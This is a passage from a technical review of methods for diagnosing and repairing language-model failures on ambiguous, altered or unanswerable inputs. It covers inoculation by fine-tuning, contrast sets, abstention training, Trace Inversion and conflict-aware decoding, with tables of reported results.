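| Noticing but answering anyway | Reasons that "she" could be either woman, then replies "Maria" | 40 | Reward or instruct the model to act on what it has noticed |

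More examples of ambiguity would be a poor first choice for this model, since it already identifies the ambiguity in most of the inputs it gets wrong. Rewarding abstention in general could also make it abstain on some of the 95 clear inputs it now answers correctly.

To find out whether such a breakdown of the results leads to better repairs, researchers have to make the suggested change and test the model again on both flawed and sound inputs. They also need to compare the outcome with what the same amount of ordinary training would have achieved.

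### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A low score on altered inputs may mean that the training data lacked such inputs, that the model cannot handle them, or that the test itself has some peculiarity. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes a way to tell these causes apart by fine-tuning the model on a small number of altered examples, then retesting it on the original test and on altered examples held back from training.

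| Original test after fine-tuning | Altered test after fine-tuning | Likely source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Rises to about the same level | The training data lacked such examples |
| Stays high | Stays low | The model |
| Falls | May rise or not | The two datasets follow conflicting patterns, often because the altered test is too narrow |

One altered test for natural language inference added "and true is true" to the hypothesis. Fine-tuning the ESIM model on only 100 such examples closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on the original and altered tests, so the training data was at fault. Fine-tuning on misspelled examples hardly helped, which suggested that the model itself was at fault there.

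A test of numerical reasoning gave the third result. After training on 100 examples, ESIM closed the whole gap but did substantially worse on the original test. It can't have learned arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs. In the numerical test, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". Three simple rules based on patterns like this were enough to score over 80%.

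A model that fails to improve after fine-tuning might only need more examples. Liu and colleagues also warn that the result means little if most of the altered examples share one label, because the model will learn to give that label every time. This is a particular risk with ambiguous inputs. A model fine-tuned on 100 ambiguous passages and no clear ones could learn to abstain on everything, so the fine-tuning set needs the clear versions too.

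### Fine-tuning on contrast sets

In *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, Petrov (2025) applied nearly the same procedure to contrast sets, using ELECTRA-small, a model with only 14 million parameters. A program altered SNLI examples to make 14,363 new ones with changed labels. Petrov fine-tuned the model on 20% of them and tested it on the rest.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
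| SNLI | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Contrast set | 74.9% | 90.7% |

According to the table above, this is the first outcome, and the fault lay in the training data. However, the same program generated the training and test examples, so the model may have learned how that program edits sentences, which would produce the same scores. The gains also levelled off only after about 1,500 examples, many more than the 100 that ESIM needed for its easiest tests.

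Some of the labels may also be wrong. In Petrov's opening example, the premise is that friends are hiking up a rocky mountain trail, and the hypothesis that people are hiking on a forest trail is labeled a contradiction. Mountain trails often run through forests, so "neutral" seems the better label.

Petrov also sorted by type 20 errors from before fine-tuning and 20 from after. The share due to ambiguity rose from 10% to 30%, while the share due to overlapping words fell from 35% to 10%. Over the same period, the model's overall error rate fell from 25.1% to 9.3%. As a share of all test items, errors due to word overlap therefore fell from about 8.8% to 0.9%, while errors due to ambiguity changed little, from 2.5% to 2.8%. If the samples are representative, the training reduced the model's reliance on a superficial cue but did not improve how it handles ambiguity. However, with only 20 errors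 in each sample, 10% is two errors.

Sanwal (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets*, reports a similar gain for the same model. A program replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms, and the model's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. After fine-tuning on a training set made for this purpose, accuracy rose to 85.5%. Despite the paper's title, these are paraphrase tests, because a synonym is supposed to leave the label unchanged. The result shows that training on one kind of edit can teach a model to disregard it. A model that learns to keep its answer when a word changes might even do worse on true contrast sets, where the edit changes the label, but Sanwal did not test this.

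The swaps do not always preserve the label either. One premise describes a woman painting stars on a picture of a flag, and the hypothesis changes from "The woman is sewing" to "The woman is a tailor". The model correctly answered "neutral" for the second hypothesis, since a tailor can paint, but Sanwal labels that hypothesis a contradiction and counts the answer as an error.

Neither study tested the effect of adding an equal amount of ordinary data, but *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) did. Adding minimally edited examples to the training data improved results on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of unedited examples. The edited examples could also make models less robust to difficult tests. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which deals with statements about tables, fine-tuning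 on 100 to 300 altered examples raised scores on altered tests but lowered them on the original ones. Contrast sets may therefore be more useful for finding a weakness than for correcting it through training.

### Repairing "noticed but answered anyway"

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a fix for models that detect that a question lacks information but do not abstain. They used a judge model to check whether a model's reasoning had identified the lack of information, and compared this with its final reply. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model first review the information and label the question answerable or unanswerable. If it labels the question unanswerable, it must stop and abstain.

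The model first learns this format from 1,091 worked examples. Then, during reinforcement learning, it tries each question several times, and training favours the replies with the highest reward. Replies receive part of the reward for using the format and acting in line with the declaration. They also score 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for declining a sound question. Another small term in the reward discourages long reasoning when the model has wrongly answered a flawed question.

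The researchers compared this with a prompt that told the model to check for missing information, and with "plain" reinforcement learning on the same questions using only the task reward. Their figures allow the same breakdown as in the invented profile. The first three columns divide the flawed questions by percentage, and the last gives the percentage of sound questions that the model declined.

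| Model and method | Abstained | Noticed but answered | Did not notice | Sound questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, original | 18.6 | 26.7 | 54.7 | 0.0 |
| With prompt | 52.7 | 3.8 | 43.5 | 0.4 |
| With plain training | 52.7 | 12.0 | 35.3 | 0.6 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 | 0.2 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking, original | 21.1 | 31.8 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| With prompt | 65.8 | 7.0 | 27.2 | 1.2 |
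| With plain training | 63.6 | 5.8 | 30.6 | 1.0 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4 | 0.5 | 27.1 | 5.3 |

The breakdown assumes that a model never abstains without noticing the problem. Five annotators found no exception among 200 abstentions.

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the failure it was designed to fix, partly because the training directly rewards the model for stopping as soon as it has declared a question unanswerable. The effect on unnoticed flaws was less predictable. In Qwen, the share of unnoticed flaws was the same as with the prompt, so nearly all the benefit over prompting came from acting on flaws the model had noticed. In DeepSeek, most of the benefit came from noticing more flaws. The training evidently worked in different ways in the two models, although Gu and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

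Judge-Then-Solve also caused more false abstentions than plain training, though both penalized them equally. If one question in 20 lacked information, replacing plain training with Judge-Then-Solve in Qwen would add about nine needless abstentions for every useful one. Gu and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile in fields such as medicine, where an unsupported answer can do serious harm, but a developer might not accept it for a general assistant.

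*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* starts from a related diagnosis. On unanswerable questions, models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but then carried on. The researchers therefore used a reward that falls with the amount of reasoning after that point:

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

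Here, a is 1 if the response is right and 0 if wrong, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 5, abstains correctly and stops after 20 sentences, the reward is 0.625. If it stops after 8 sentences, the reward is 0.81. Delaying the first mention could also raise the reward, but the researchers found that the reasoning became shorter instead.

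They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by 17.5 percentage points on average, according to the main results (the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points, and reasoning became 44% shorter. Two simpler rewards served as controls:

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Average reasoning on unanswerable questions, in tokens |
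|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | – | 1,261 |
| Right response only | −2 points | 1,170 |
| Right response, with a penalty for length | −9 points | 243 |
| Right response, with a penalty for reasoning after noticing | −3 points | 591 |

All three rewards made the models abstain more reliably, so a developer who only wanted better abstention could have rewarded correct responses and ignored the reasoning. The diagnosis did, however, lead to a good way of saving computation.

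### Pairwise training and an equal amount of ordinary training

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace poor abstention to training that rewards only the final answer. Such training can reinforce a lucky guess or faulty reasoning, and may make models more willing to answer when they shouldn't. They propose teaching a model to judge reasoning before this training begins. The model reads two solutions to the same mathematics problem and learns to say which is more trustworthy, or that both are good or both bad. To produce the verdicts it learns from, a much larger model judged each pair eight times, and the researchers kept only pairs for which at least five verdicts agreed.

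The training used 70,352 of these comparisons and 9,484 ordinary solutions, and reinforcement learning on mathematics usually followed. To test whether the comparisons mattered, Li and colleagues trained other copies on the same total number of examples, all 79,836 of them ordinary solutions. The table gives F1 scores for abstention on AbstentionBench, under a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining.

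| Model | Standard training (9,484 solutions) | Equal amount of ordinary training | Pairwise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.4 | 57.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6 | 67.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.7 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.8 | 64.4 | 66.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B (no reinforcement learning) | 64.9 | 62.2 | 66.0 |

Pairwise training beat standard training by an average of 5.8 points, but it beat an equal amount of ordinary training by only 0.6. About nine-tenths of the average gain therefore came with the extra training. The comparisons seem to help larger models more, since training on them worked worse than training on ordinary solutions for the two smallest models and better for the other three. The differences are small and the models come from three families, so this trend needs confirming.

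Needless abstentions hardly changed in the 14B and 8B models but rose more in the 3B model. The published precision and abstention rates imply that, compared with standard training, they went from 1.6% to 2.0% of all replies in the 14B model, from 2.8% to 2.5% in the 8B model, and from 2.2% to 3.8% in the 3B model.

Training directly on abstentions led to much lower accuracy on answerable questions than pairwise training did. Li and colleagues trained another copy on the same total number of examples, about 23,000 of them unanswerable problems with abstentions as the target responses. Under the ordinary prompt, the 14B model then answered 76.7% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 85.2% after pairwise training. With a prompt that invited abstention, the figures were 68.1% and 84.0%. The directly trained model had a higher F1 for abstention, so a comparison on that score alone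 would have favored it despite its lower accuracy on answerable questions.

Li and colleagues also tested the 4B models, without further training, on the conflicting search results collected by Cattan and colleagues. The scores are averages over eight attempts.

| 4B model | Sources agree | Some sources outdated | Sources leave the matter unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 68.4% | 51.2% | 42.1% |
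| Equal amount of ordinary training | 74.1% | 50.6% | 17.9% |
| Pairwise training | 80.4% | 61.5% | 35.1% |

Ordinary mathematics training cut the model's score on unsettled questions by more than half, while pairwise training preserved most of the original score. The scoring required models to abstain on these questions, whereas Cattan and colleagues wanted a neutral description of the disagreement, so the last column may undercount good replies.

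### Checking which question the model answered

Developers can also add a check without changing the model. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, treat a failure to abstain as a sign that the model has answered a different question from the one it received. Their method, Trace Inversion, has the model write out its reasoning, then reconstructs the question from that reasoning alone. The system abstains if at least two of three comparisons find that the reconstruction differs too much from the original. The comparisons are a sentence-similarity measure, a judgement by the model, and a check by a separate safety model of whether the original supports the reconstruction.

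One BBQ item describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The method reconstructed a different question from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which asked who was "more likely" to be uncomfortable. The model had replaced a question about two particular people with one about a stereotype. The sentence-similarity measure did not detect this small change, but the safety model did.

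With four models and nine datasets, the method beat five alternatives in 33 of 36 cases. Its accuracy was on average 8.7% better than the strongest alternative's in each case. Accuracy means abstaining when the model's answer would have been wrong and answering when it would have been right. A system therefore gets credit for catching ordinary mistakes as well as flawed questions, and only three of the nine datasets contain unanswerable questions. On those three, the method averaged 78.4%, 66.6% and 64.5%. The measure also combines false and missed abstentions, so it doesn't show how many sound questions the system declined. The method calls the model several times for each question, although two of the alternatives use more compute.

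Trace Inversion relies on a model's reasoning to reveal how it misread the input. In the ferry passage, the reasoning "Maria is the subject, so she missed the ferry" shows how the model chose Maria. If the model only restates the question and gives a name, its reasoning doesn't show how it reached the answer.

### Detecting ambiguity by changing words

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for ambiguity by checking whether a model's answers change when the wording changes slightly. Earlier methods had a language model paraphrase the question, but a model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, and may settle on one reading. Chen and colleagues instead use fixed rules that involve no interpretation, such as replacing "largest" with "biggest" or "Who won?" with "Which person won?" They then measure how much the answers disagree with one another. On one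 set of questions about images, the detection AUC fell from 0.708 to 0.637 when a model did the paraphrasing.

The improvement over other methods is small. The version that needs no access to the model's internals averaged 0.62 to 0.64 across four datasets, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best alternative. On AmbigQA, the only one of the four built from questions people typed into Google, it scored 0.630, 0.501 and 0.516 with three models, and the last two scores are close to chance.

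An analysis of the detector's errors explains part of its weakness. On one set of 720 questions about images, it caught 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and raised false alarms on 46 of 180 clear ones. Of the 164 ambiguous questions it missed, 154 were unclear about what a word such as "it" or "that" referred to. In many of these cases the model consistently chose the same object, so its answers varied too little for the detector to flag the question. The detector would also miss the ambiguity if a model always took "she" to mean Maria. Almost half of the false alarms were on counting questions, where answers vary because the model counts badly.

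Chen and colleagues then used the detector's output to improve answers. They showed Qwen3-4B up to three reworded questions that had produced unusually varied answers, along with its usual answer to each, and told it to commit to one answer. In a control version, they gave it the same amount of material, but as extra answers to the original question. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched a reference exactly.

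| Questions | First answer | With extra answers | With reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | 12.2 | 20.9 | 26.5 |
| AmbigQA, unambiguous | 16.3 | 25.2 | 34.4 |
| ABG-CoQA, ambiguous | 22.8 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| ABG-CoQA, unambiguous | 17.1 | 20.3 | 25.2 |

The control accounts for 40% to 61% of each gain, so the reworded questions do contribute. But on AmbigQA the gain was larger for unambiguous questions, which means the procedure mainly makes a small model's answers more consistent. It also pushes the model to choose one reading of an ambiguous question.

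### Choosing between memory and a document

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, some methods try to make the model rely more on the document. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, built TriState-Bench to show when that helps and when it does harm. They first ask a model about each fact in three ways without a document. If all three answers are right, they treat the fact as known; if all three are wrong, as unknown; and they drop the rest. They then supply a document, which gives three states:

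| State | Model's own answer | Document | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Wrong | Right | Follow the document |
| Resistance | Right | Wrong | Keep the original answer |
| Agreement | Right | Right | Stay correct |

The test by Longpre and colleagues always counted answers that followed the text as correct. These labels avoid that weakness because they depend on what each model has learned.

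The proposed repair changes how the model picks each word. Let p₀ be the word probabilities without the document and p₁ those with it. The method combines them as

q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1−τ) · p₁(y)^τ

If τ is 0, the document has no effect. If τ is 1, the model behaves as usual, and above 1 the method exaggerates the document's influence. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives Paris 90% and Lyon 10%, but a false document changes this to 30% and 70%. With τ at 2, as in one earlier method, Lyon gets 98%.

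Jiang and colleagues set a new τ for each word. If the highest probability is greater without the document, they lower τ below 1, and otherwise they raise it. The size of the change depends on how much the two sets of probabilities differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the highest probability is greater without the document (90% against 70%), and the two sets differ by about 0.30. They therefore lower τ to 0.70, which makes Paris narrowly the most likely word, at 51%.

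The table shows the percentage of exact matches on 400 questions per state, with ordinary word selection and with the new method.

| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 | 64.8 → 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 | 82.8 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 | 93.8 → 93.8 |

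None of the four earlier methods in the comparison scored above 3.5% on resistance. An overall score would not have shown that these methods almost always fail when the document is wrong, so here a detailed diagnosis did suggest a better repair. Three of the four models lost two to four points on correction, although Jiang and colleagues say that the gain in resistance does not sacrifice it. Qwen2.5 7B also dropped from 60.4% to 48.4% on Natural Questions, where the documents are reliable.

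Resistance also remains low, given that Llama 3 8B would score about 92% on those questions if it ignored the documents. The method treats confidence as a sign of being right, so a confidently mistaken model will override a correct document. The method also always chooses one answer and does not report the conflict in any of the three states.

### A general skill or a learned template

A model trained on one kind of altered input may have learned only to recognise such inputs. Stronger evidence of a general skill would be success on types of flaw absent from its training, on inputs from other sources, and on flaws that occur naturally. False abstention should also not rise, because it is easy to make a model abstain more on everything, as Lavi and colleagues did by adding a single internal direction. The table applies these criteria to the studies that trained models.

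| Study | New type of flaw | New source | Natural inputs | False abstention | Comparison with other training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | No | No | No | No abstention option | None |
| Sanwal | No | No | No | No abstention option | None |
| Gu and colleagues | No, always missing information | Yes, including history and medicine | Mostly edited questions | Rose by 5 to 8 points | Same questions, simpler reward |
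| *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* | No | No, new items from the same two benchmarks | Some | Accuracy on sound questions fell by 3 points | Same questions, simpler rewards |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, no flawed questions in training | Yes | Yes, real search results | Little change, except in the smallest model | Equal number of ordinary examples |

Pairwise training passed the most tests, but its study also used the strictest comparison, which nearly eliminated its average advantage. The methods in the other studies might also show smaller gains when compared with an equal amount of untargeted training.

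The three methods that don't change the model's weights can't have taught it a template, but the other tests still apply to them. Trace Inversion worked with several kinds of flawed question, though its pooled measure doesn't show false abstentions separately. The word-changing detector was weakest on natural questions. The conflict-aware method dealt only with wrong documents that the researchers had written, and it lost accuracy on some reliable ones.

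Neither these studies nor the training comparison in *RefusalBench* directly tested the idea behind the invented profile. A direct test would train one copy of a model on the type of flaw it handles worst and another on the same number of examples spread across all types. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) offers a suitable design. It fine-tunes a separate copy of a model on each type of edit, tests every copy on every type, and compares them with copies trained on a mixture. For the invented profile, the copy trained on ambiguity would need to beat the copy trained on the mixture on new, naturally ambiguous questions while still answering about 95 of the 100 clear ones.
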